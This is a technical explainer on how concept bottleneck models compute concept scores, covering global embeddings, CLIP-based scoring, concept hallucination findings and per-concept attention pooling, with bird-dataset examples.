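# How concept bottleneck models compute concept scores from images: attention over local features and global embeddings

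## What a concept bottleneck model computes

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores an image on a list of concepts, which are properties with ordinary names such as "white throat" or "striped wing". It then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can therefore read the scores and change any they disagree with, which an ordinary image classifier does not allow. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form, but the idea is older. The paper cites systems from 2009 that used it to recognise faces and animals. Neural networks that predict the class directly from pixels soon surpassed them in accuracy.

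A concept bottleneck model takes an image x, such as a photograph of a white-throated sparrow. The concept predictor, g, is a network that turns x into a vector of scores s = g(x), with one score for each concept. The label predictor, f, turns s into a class, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). Usually f is a single linear layer with one weight per concept for each species, and the model picks the species with the highest weighted sum of scores.

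Suppose, with invented numbers, that g gives the sparrow 2.0 for "white throat", 1.5 for "striped wing" and −3.0 for "red belly". If the weights for white-throated sparrow are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, its total is 2.4 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 4.5. House sparrow, with weights −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, gets −1.6 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 0.8. White-throated sparrow scores higher because of the "white throat" concept, which adds 2.4 to its total and subtracts 1.6 from house sparrow's.

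Scores on this open-ended scale are called logits. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts a logit into a probability, so that 2.0 becomes 0.88 and −3.0 becomes 0.05. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish soft scores, which keep the probability, from hard scores, which round it to 0 or 1. A soft score preserves the model's uncertainty about a badly lit throat. It also allows concept leakage, in which a score contains information about the class or other concepts that the concept's true value does not.

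Later variants relax this scheme but keep its two stages. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes some that represent each concept by a vector, and others that let some image information reach f without passing through the concepts.

### The bird data

Training g requires labels for which concepts are true of each image. Most comparisons of concept bottleneck models take these labels from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr and filtered by paid online workers. The workers also marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on every image. These fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one body part; belly colour alone accounts for 15 attributes. Five workers per image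 clicked on the location of 15 parts, such as the throat, and noted whether each part was visible. The dataset uses the median of their clicks as the part's position, or keypoint. Researchers can use these keypoints to check whether a "white throat" score depends on the part of the image that shows the throat.

The standard split, as given in Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, has 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, with about 30 training images per species. That is too few to train a vision network well from scratch, so researchers start from a pretrained one. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, which many pretrained networks were trained on, so a network may already have been trained on some of the test images.

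Concept bottleneck models usually use only 112 of the 312 attributes, a subset chosen by Koh and colleagues. The workers were not birders, and one might call a belly red where another chose rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow images, for example, all crow images were labeled as having black wings. The researchers then dropped any attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left the 112.

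The vote removed noise, but it also gave all training images of a species identical concept labels, so a sparrow photographed from behind is still labelled as having a white throat. Because the species determines every concept label, a concept predictor could recognise the sparrow by its head and infer the wing concepts without using the wing or losing concept accuracy.

### Three ways to train the two parts

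Each training image x is labeled with its species y and a vector c of true concept values. The concept loss L_C(g(x), c) grows as the scores g(x) differ more from c, and the class loss L_Y grows as the predicted class differs more from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses, both summed over the training images.

Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor f is therefore trained on true concept values and receives predicted ones only at test time. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f on its outputs by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to g's typical mistakes. For example, if g often fails to detect white throats, f can put less weight on that concept.

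Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c).

The positive number λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the class loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with an unusually narrow layer. As λ grows, the model approaches the result of sequential training. At values in between, the class loss can affect the concept scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) objected in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that this encourages leakage, and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice.

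The original experiments used CUB and a set of 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the X-rays, the model predicted the severity of arthritis on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The table compares the results with those of a "standard" model, which has the same architecture but no concept loss. RMSE is the root mean square error, in points on the severity scale.

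| Training | Bird species error | Bird concept error | Knee severity RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

These numbers are now dated. They come from Inception-v3 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks from the mid-2010s that Koh and colleagues fine-tuned for each task. The important result in 2020 was that the bottleneck reduced performance so little. It did no harm on the knee task, and with joint training it lowered accuracy on the bird task by about two and a half percentage points. The bird concept errors are less impressive than they look, because each concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, on average, and a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about a tenth of the time.

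Koh and colleagues also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. During training each species had its own kind of background, and at test time they shuffled the pairing. The standard model's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint bottleneck model's reached 48.2%. They explain, plausibly, that many species share a concept such as "white throat", so it appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. But the joint model's concept error was 6.9%, more than twice its value on the ordinary photographs. Some of the increase may come from the cutting and pasting, but the rest suggests that the background still affected the scores. That would be a failure of locality, which *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) describes as the requirement that a concept score depend only on the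 image region that shows the concept.

### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with their own value, and f is run again. Suppose shade falls across the sparrow's throat and g returns −1.0 for "white throat" instead of 2.0. With the same invented weights, the score for white-throated sparrow drops to 0.9 and the score for house sparrow rises to 3.2, so the model wrongly predicts house sparrow. A birder who can see the throat can correct the "white throat" score, which may change the predicted class.

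The birder answers "yes" or "no", but f takes a logit as input. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced "yes" with the 95th percentile of g's scores for that concept across the training images, and "no" with the 5th percentile. If the 95th percentile is 2.5, the totals become 5.1 for white-throated sparrow and 0.4 for house sparrow. Koh and colleagues also changed related concepts together, on the reasonable assumption that a person who looks at a throat reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about every possible colour.

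The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets' labels, not from a birder or radiologist, so they were free of the mistakes a person would make. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird images, performance didn't improve much until several groups of concepts had been corrected, partly because the order of correction was random and many corrections were irrelevant to the bird shown.

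How well interventions work depends on how the model was trained. Independent models gained most, as expected, because their label predictor learned from true concept values. A joint knee model with a low λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when true values replaced its scores. Its scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to depend on the drifted scores. A model can have this problem and still classify accurately. Feeding f probabilities instead of logits made interventions on the joint bird model work better but raised its species error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

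### What the backbone hands over

Nearly all of g's computation happens in the backbone, a vision network already trained on a large image collection. Koh and colleagues adjusted its weights for their tasks. Many later models keep the backbone frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed and only a small part on top is trained.

A convolutional backbone such as ResNet produces a feature map, which is a coarse grid over the image with a feature vector at each position. Averaging these vectors gives a global embedding, a single vector for the whole image.

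Vision transformers also produce local features and a global embedding. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which makes N = HW/P² patches. If the sparrow photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels and P is 16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. It also adds one extra learned vector, the class token, to the sequence. After the last layer, there is one patch token for each of the 196 grid positions, and the final state of the class token serves as the global embedding. The paper also flattens a convolutional feature map into the same kind of sequence, so a concept predictor can treat both types of backbone alike.

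A patch token can contain information about more than its own square of the image, because every layer of a vision transformer mixes information between all positions. The token at the bird's throat, for example, can also encode the beak or the branch.

What the tokens contain also depends on how the backbone was trained, and two families of backbones matter most here. One is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with texts. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into one vector of length 1 in a shared space. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, training takes the cosine of the angle between every image vector and every text vector and multiplies it by a learned scale factor. A cross-entropy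 loss then trains the encoders to pick the right text for each image and the right image for each text. After training, one can compare the vector for "a bird with a white throat" directly with a photograph's vector. However, the loss is computed from the image's global embedding, with no separate target for any patch.

DINO models, from Meta, learn from images without text. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) calls the method self-distillation with no labels. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops and distortions of the same photograph. The student gets both small and large crops, and the teacher gets only large ones. Each outputs a probability distribution over a set of unnamed categories, P_s for the student and P_t for the teacher. Training adjusts the student to minimise the cross-entropy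 −P_t · log P_s, while the teacher's weights follow as a moving average of the student's (*Generalization of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Protein Localization Across Microscopy Domains*, 2026). For example, to match the teacher's output from a crop of a bird's wing, the student has to infer what it can about the whole bird from the wing.

Later versions also train the patch tokens directly. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), whose core training data is a curated set of 1,689 million images, combines the image-level loss with a patch-level one, in which the student reconstructs patch features. Because the patch tokens deteriorate as training continues, a further loss, Gram anchoring, is added late in training to keep the similarities between them close to those in an earlier state of the network. Unless someone aligns it with text afterwards, a DINO backbone has no vector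 for "white throat", so the concept predictor must learn the concept from annotated images.

### Scaled dot-product attention

One more piece of machinery is necessary, because it is the usual way to draw a single vector out of many patch tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined scaled dot-product attention for machine translation, and vision transformers use the same operation to mix their tokens. It takes a query q, which is a vector standing for what to look for, and for each position i a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. In the simplest case both the key and the value are linear functions of the patch token at i. The weight of position i is

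aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d),

and the output is the weighted average Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ. Here q · kᵢ is the dot product, which is large when query and key point the same way, d is the number of components in each of them, and j runs over all N positions. The step from dot products to weights is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes them add up to one.

Suppose an image had three patches, showing the throat, the wing and the branch, and their scaled products with a query were 2, 0 and 0. The weights would be about 0.79 for the throat and 0.11 for each of the others. If all three products were equal, each patch would get a weight of one third, and attention would reduce to averaging.

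Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the components of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so the products grow large when the vectors are long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one position, with almost no gradient for the others.

For the sparrow, the backbone supplies one global embedding and 196 patch tokens, of which perhaps a handful lie on the throat. The function g has to produce a single number for "white throat" from these. It can compute that number from the global embedding, where throat, branch and sky are already mixed together, or from the patch tokens, using attention or some other way of matching concepts to patches to select the relevant ones. The label predictor doesn't settle the choice, because it receives one number per concept in either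 case. The training losses don't settle it either, because they compare that number with an annotation that has no location in it. So which features should the model use to compute a concept score?

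## Scores from one embedding of the whole image

The simplest concept predictor uses only the global embedding. Here z is that embedding, p₁ to p_N are the patch tokens, and s_k is the score for concept k. The four usual ways to compute s_k from z differ mainly in where the vector for a concept, such as "white throat", comes from.

### A linear head and the map inside it

A linear head learns a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each concept from annotated images:

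s_k = w_k · z + b_k.

Concept scores are more accurate if the backbone has also been trained on the concepts. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear heads to a network trained only on the classes, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72, compared with 0.84 in their bottleneck models.

Many convolutional backbones compute z by averaging their local features, so that z = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ. Substituting this into the formula gives

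s_k = (1/N) Σᵢ (w_k · pᵢ + b_k).

The image's score is therefore the average of N patch scores, all computed with the same head. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this identity to locate objects with networks trained only on class labels. They replaced the last layers of several networks with average pooling and one linear layer, then drew a box around the largest region where the patch scores exceeded 20% of the maximum. Their best version had a localisation error of 37.1% on ImageNet when allowed five guesses, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with annotated boxes.

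A concept predictor with average pooling thus has a spatial map for "white throat" and gives every patch the same weight, 1/N. Suppose an image has three patches, and the head assigns 6.3 to the throat, 0.2 to the wing and −0.5 to the branch. The average is 2.0, the sparrow's score from the earlier example. But patch scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 also average 2.0, so the concept loss is no lower for the map that peaks at the throat.

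Equal weights may even discourage a network from basing a throat concept's score on the throat. If four of 196 patches lie on the throat and the rest contribute nothing, each of the four must score 98 to bring the average to 2.0. Small contributions from patches all over the bird could produce the same average. Zhou and colleagues favoured average pooling for a similar reason. It rewards a network for finding every informative part of an object, whereas max pooling, which keeps only the highest patch score, rewards it for finding one. In their tests, average pooling outlined objects better, with a localisation error of 43.0% against 45.3%, but the same tendency to cover the whole object is probably a drawback for finding a bird's throat.

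### Concept vectors from images and from text

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the backbone frozen and looked for each concept as a direction in its embedding space. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and trained a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups. The vector u_k perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept, and the score is

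s_k = (z · u_k) / ‖u_k‖².

The score measures how far the image embedding z extends in the direction of the concept vector u_k, in multiples of u_k's length. The example images used to find u_k can come from a different dataset than the images the model will classify. A model with CLIP as its backbone needs no example images, because CLIP's text encoder can turn the word "stripes" into a concept vector.

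On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, the original model's accuracy was 70.1%. Accuracy fell to 52.0% with 170 concepts learned from images and to 60.0% with 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder. A hybrid version reached 69.1% by adding a linear layer directly from z to the classes, so part of its prediction bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warned that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

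Each score comes from its own dot product, so two concepts with similar vectors will both score highly on the same image content. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead reconstructs the image embedding from a sparse combination of concepts, which should make it harder to count the same content twice.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, did without concept annotations entirely. For their model, LaBo, they had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, split these into short phrases and removed the class names. By default they kept 50 phrases per class, choosing ones that were distinctive and varied. The score of a phrase is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector t_k for the phrase:

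s_k = (z · t_k) / (‖z‖ ‖t_k‖).

CLIP's vectors have length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity. Some later models don't normalise the image vector z, so the score is ‖z‖ times the cosine, as *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out. This doesn't change how concepts rank within one image, but it can change how images rank for one concept.

LaBo trains only a label predictor, not a concept predictor. To test whether its concept scores match their phrases, Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images with the highest score for a phrase and asked which ones the phrase described. Annotators picked an average of only 14.1% of the images across 11 datasets. They picked 22.5% when the phrases were chosen at random, so selecting phrases that separate the classes well made the scores match the phrases less well.

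### Where the pooling identity breaks

The equal-weights map exists only if z is a plain average and the score is linear in z. A class token is not a plain average, because the last layer computes it from the previous layer's tokens using attention weights that depend on the image. Its value does not depend on the final patch tokens. One can still apply w_k to those patch tokens and plot the result, but the average of that map is not the score. CLIP's ResNet versions don't produce a plain average either, because they end in an attention layer instead of average pooling, as *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) describes.

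Cosine similarity fails the second condition because it divides by the length of z, which depends on every patch. Suppose the text vector for "white throat" is (1, 0) and an image has two patches, a throat at (3, 0) and a branch at (0, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5), and its cosine with the text is 0.95. The two patches' own cosines are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If the branch is replaced with a more prominent one at (0, 4), the average becomes (1.5, 2) and the "white throat" score drops to 0.6, even though the throat hasn't changed and the branch's dot product with the text is still zero.

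### Copying CLIP's scores onto another backbone

LaBo's method works only with a backbone that shares a space with text. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed this restriction by using CLIP as a teacher. Their concept predictor is a linear layer on the frozen features of any backbone:

s = W z.

To train W, they first computed CLIP's similarity between every training image and every concept. For concept k this gives a list P_k, with one entry per image, and the linear layer produces a matching list q_k. They shifted and scaled both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubed every entry, and adjusted W to maximise the cosine between the results:

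sim_k = (q̄_k³ · P̄_k³) / (‖q̄_k³‖ ‖P̄_k³‖).

The bar marks a standardised list. Cubing gives most of the influence to images with extreme scores, because an entry three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while an entry one standard deviation above it stays at 1. Oikarinen and colleagues then dropped every concept whose similarity on held-out images was below 0.45. The loss ignores shift and scale, so only comparisons between images are meaningful, and a score of zero does not mean that a concept is absent.

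If the backbone ends in average pooling, the identity holds for W z, so each score has an exact map over the patches. But W was trained to reproduce CLIP's score for the whole image, so any mistakes in that score become part of the training signal.

The table gives the original results on the CUB birds, each next to the accuracy of a comparable model without a bottleneck.

| Method | Backbone | With bottleneck | Without |
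|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM (2022) | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| LaBo (2022) | CLIP | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| Label-free CBM (2023) | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 74.3% | 76.7% |

These figures are dated and comparable only within a row. Oikarinen and colleagues took their ResNet-18 from the same source as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, yet the two papers report accuracies of 76.7% and 61.2% respectively. The results showed that a bottleneck without hand-labelled training images could come within a few percentage points of an ordinary classifier's accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues say their Label-free CBM was the first to do this on ImageNet, with 72.0% against the ordinary classifier's 76.1%.

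Recent papers still use these scoring methods. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) starts from CLIP similarities, rescales each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the training set, and then tries to group concepts whose scores rise and fall together. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses the cubed cosine loss to match a new concept layer to CLIP's predictions.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts with CLIP's text vectors for the concepts and adjusts them. One loss term keeps the vectors near their starting points, and another rewards agreement with CLIP's class predictions. On CUB, the model scored 46.5% on a combined measure of accuracy on seen and unseen species, while CLIP with the same backbone scored 47.4%. In a test on ImageNet classes, putting more weight on agreement with CLIP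 raised accuracy slightly, but concepts unrelated to the image began to appear in the explanations.

### Whether the score follows the concept

Class accuracy is weak evidence that a "long tail" score is related to tails. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by replacing the concept vectors with random ones to see whether the model can classify well without meaningful concepts. A more direct check is to compare the scores with annotations. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this for the 112 usual CUB concepts in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* CLIP's concept labels had an average precision of 0.53 and recall of 0.58. Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, reached 0.97 and 0.90.

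Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested what a high CLIP score depends on. They chose a class, a concept typical of it, and a second class that never has the concept. One of their CUB triplets is the orchard oriole, "long tail" and the least auklet, a stubby seabird. They then compared three groups of images: orioles with a visible tail, orioles with no visible tail, and auklets. The first group should score well above the other two if the score depends on the tail, whereas both oriole groups should score about the same if it depends on the species.

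They tested ten such triplets on CUB, ten on ImageNet and nine on MonumAI, a set of 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images without the concept scored higher than images of the same class that had it. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Class with concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
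|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

Random guessing would give a failure rate of 50%. On CUB, hiding the concept raised the average score by 0.03, when it should have lowered it, while changing the species lowered the score by almost 3 points. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination. For example, the score for "long tail" is high because the bird looks like an oriole.

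Some of the experiment's weaknesses exaggerate the effect. A tail is often missing from a photograph because the shot is a close-up, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which raises those images' scores. On CUB they used Grounding DINO's boxes to decide whether a concept was visible, and each mistake would narrow the gap between the two groups. The experiment also covered only 29 triplets. Still, only a large bias could hide a real difference on all three datasets, and the gap between classes is so much larger than the gap between the two groups that the basic finding is hard to doubt.

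Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* by keeping the image fixed and changing the text. Replacing the right class name with a wrong one, such as "bird" with "car", lowered the similarity by 5.91 points on average over six datasets. Replacing a suitable description with an absurd one, such as "a bird with a red beak" with "a bird with blue wheels", lowered it by 0.23. They also report that accuracy fell from 78.24% with class names to 24.31% with descriptions alone. This drop is weaker evidence, because many species have a red beak and even a model that matched descriptions to images perfectly would confuse them.

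The image embedding may still contain the information, because both experiments measure only how well an image vector matches a text vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings could recover which attribute belongs to which object in a scene, although cosine similarity with text could not. A linear head or a support vector machine might therefore separate photographs of orioles with visible tails from those without, using the same z that fails in the probe. However, it would need training labels that differ between photographs of the same species, and the usual CUB labels are the same for every photograph of a species.

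### Dividing the score among patches

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) shows how to divide a class token's score among the patches, even though the token has no equal-weights map. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to the running state of every token, so the final class token is its initial value plus everything the layers have added to it. Those additions come from attention and from a small network that processes each token on its own. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens.

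Since all of these steps are sums, the dot product with a text vector t distributes over them:

S = Σ_l Σ_h Σᵢ A_{l,h,i} + ε, where A_{l,h,i} = t · P W_{l,h} (α_{l,h,i} v_{l,h,i}).

Here α is the attention weight from the class token to token i in head h of layer l, and v is the value vector at that token. W is the head's output matrix, and P projects the result into the space that images and texts share. The remainder ε contains the initial class token and the contributions of the small networks. Summing a patch's terms over all layers and heads gives its share of the score.

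When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the small networks with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one to three points. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, where some heads specialise in colours, shapes, counting or places. They also tested CLIP on CUB birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Removing the heads associated with places raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9% without retraining.

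The decomposition traces only direct effects. By the time a late layer attends to the token for the branch, that token may already contain information about the throat, which the map will attribute to the branch. The sum also treats the normalisation inside the network as a fixed factor, although that factor depends on the whole image, as ‖z‖ does in the cosine.

Kazmierczak and colleagues built a correction on this decomposition, called CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability). It splits the score into an object part and a context part:

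1. For each head in each layer, smooth the map of patch contributions with a median filter. This removes isolated patches with very large values, which vision transformers tend to use for storing information about the whole image.
2. Mark the patches whose smoothed contribution is above the map's mean, and compare this region with an annotated mask of the concept. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.
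3. Average 1 − exp(−β · IoU) over a set of annotated images, where β is a positive constant. The result is the head's weight w_{l,h}, which is higher for heads whose maps tend to fall on the named part.
4. Multiply each smoothed map by w_{l,h} to get the object part and by 1 − w_{l,h} to get the context part. Sum the object part over heads, layers and patches, and use the total as the concept score.

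The split is coarser than its name suggests, because CHILI mostly strengthens some heads and weakens others. Each head has one weight for all images, concepts and patches, so a head that usually attends to the right part also passes on any background information it picks up.

Its benefits are correspondingly modest. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how well each score separates images with a concept from images of the same class without it, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 corresponds to chance.

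| Dataset | AUC, full score | AUC, CHILI | Class accuracy, full score | Class accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

CHILI lowers accuracy by less than one point, but its scores still barely distinguish birds with a visible concept from birds without one. An earlier method that corrects individual attention heads did about as well on CUB, with an AUC of 0.532. Kazmierczak and colleagues interpret the small loss of accuracy on CUB as a sign that object-related signals dominate there. Because CHILI's AUC is so close to chance, it seems at least as likely that the object score still mostly reflects the species. CHILI also needs concept masks to set its weights, which removes part of CLIP's appeal.

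### The case for a global score

Despite these failures, the global embedding is useful because it needs no annotations of where a concept is, and with CLIP it needs no concept labels at all. It also takes little compute, since each concept needs only one dot product once the backbone has run. Oikarinen and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics card in at most 20 hours. LaBo avoids this training, but it has to run CLIP on every new image.

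CLIP's training also favours using the global embedding, because it shaped the cosine between z and t_k and never directly matched patch tokens to text. This helps most when labelled images are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over its 11 datasets, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings. Part of that lead came from setting the label predictor's starting weights with GPT-3's associations between phrases and classes. With all the training data, the linear classifier was ahead by 87.4% to 85.7%.

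Finally, some concepts have no location. Gandelsman and colleagues give size and shape as examples of properties that a heatmap cannot explain. No single patch shows that a bird is small. An equal-weights average preserves area, since a bird that covers twice as many patches contributes about twice as much to the sum. Softmax attention loses that count unless the tokens themselves encode it, because its weights always add up to one. Area is also a poor guide to real size, since a wren close to the camera can fill as much of the frame as a distant hawk. To tell them apart, a model has to use the species or a nearby object of known size, such as a leaf or a feeder. The score for "small bird" should therefore depend on the rest of the image.

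## Attention pooling with one query per concept

A sparrow's throat covers only a few patches of a photograph, and average pooling gives those patches the same weight as patches of sky. Attention pooling learns the weights instead. A concept bottleneck model can learn separate weights for each concept, so that "white throat" and "striped wing" draw on different parts of the same image. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such model, CoAt-CBM.

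The same problem arose before concept bottleneck models in multiple instance learning, where each training label describes a whole bag of items rather than a single item, just as the label "white throat" describes a photograph rather than any one of its patches. According to *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020), the two simplest pooling methods make opposite errors. Averaging can miss a positive bag when only a few of its items are positive, because the many negative items outweigh them. Taking the maximum can turn a whole bag positive because of one negative item with a mistakenly high score.

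*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed a weighted average with learned weights, which can behave like either mean or max pooling. *ML-Decoder* (2021) gave each class in an image classifier its own query. *Med-AR* (2026) uses the same design to find abnormalities in chest X-rays. In CoAt-CBM, each query's pooled vector must also match a text.

### From tokens to a concept score

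CoAt-CBM's default backbone is CLIP ViT-L/14, which divides a photograph into a 16 by 16 grid. This gives 256 patch tokens, p₁ to p₂₅₆, and the concept predictor also uses the class token, p₀. It computes the score for concept k in five steps:

1. Two learned matrices turn every token into a key, W_K pᵢ, and a value, vᵢ = W_V pᵢ. The values have as many components as CLIP's text vectors.
2. The dot product of each key with the concept query q_k gives an attention logit, e_{k,i} = q_k · (W_K pᵢ) / √d. The query is a learned vector with d = 2,048 components by default.
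3. A softmax over the tokens turns the logits into weights, a_{k,i}.
4. The weighted average of the values is an image embedding for this concept alone, z_k = Σᵢ a_{k,i} vᵢ.
5. The concept score is the cosine similarity between z_k and CLIP's text vector for the concept, s_k = (z_k · t_k) / (‖z_k‖ ‖t_k‖).

A linear label predictor then maps the scores to a class. The last step is LaBo's formula with z_k in place of z. LaBo compares one image vector with every phrase, whereas CoAt-CBM computes a separate image vector for each phrase. For one test photograph of an Acadian flycatcher, CoAt-CBM's highest-scoring phrases were "whitish underparts", "olive-green upperparts" and one about a short crest. Unmodified CLIP's top phrase for this species was about females with a double green breast band.

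The algebra is simpler than the list suggests. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) points out that a key matrix and a learned query can merge into a single vector, because q_k · (W_K pᵢ) = (W_Kᵀ q_k) · pᵢ. In its experiments, removing the key matrix from attention with one query lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 71.8% to 71.7%. The values allow the same rearrangement, since t_k · (W_V pᵢ) = (W_Vᵀ t_k) · pᵢ. Let r_k be the merged vector for the query, including the factor 1/√d, and c_k the merged vector for the text. Apart from the division by lengths, the score is then

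Σᵢ a_{k,i} (c_k · pᵢ), with a_{k,i} = exp(r_k · pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(r_k · pⱼ).

Each concept therefore has two directions in token space. The direction r_k determines how much weight each token gets, and c_k determines how much evidence for the concept the token provides. If r_k is zero, all tokens get equal weight and the formula reduces to average pooling with a linear head. It matters little whether training adjusts the query or the matrix that multiplies it. *ML-Decoder* was as accurate with fixed queries as with learned ones because a learned projection followed them.

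Attention also reduces the effect of other objects in the image on the cosine. In the earlier example, the text vector was (1, 0), the throat's vector was (3, 0), and a prominent branch with vector (0, 4) lowered the score for the same throat to 0.6. If the throat's attention logit is 4 and the branch's is 0, their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. The pooled vector is then about (2.95, 0.07), and its cosine with the text vector is above 0.99.

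The class token has no position and summarises the whole image, so a query that gives it most of the weight produces a score close to a global one. The formulas don't prevent this, and an attention map over the patches wouldn't reveal it unless the map also showed the class token's share of the weight.

### Four patches, then 196

Suppose a photograph has four patches, showing the throat, the wing, a branch and the sky. Their evidence for "white throat", c_k · pᵢ, is 2, −1, −1 and −1. Weighting the patches equally and leaving out the division by lengths gives a score of (2 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25, which is negative even though the throat is plainly white.

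If the attention logits are now 4, 0, 0 and 0, the throat's weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.948, and each of the other three weights is about 0.017. The score becomes 0.948 × 2 − 3 × 0.017, or about 1.84.

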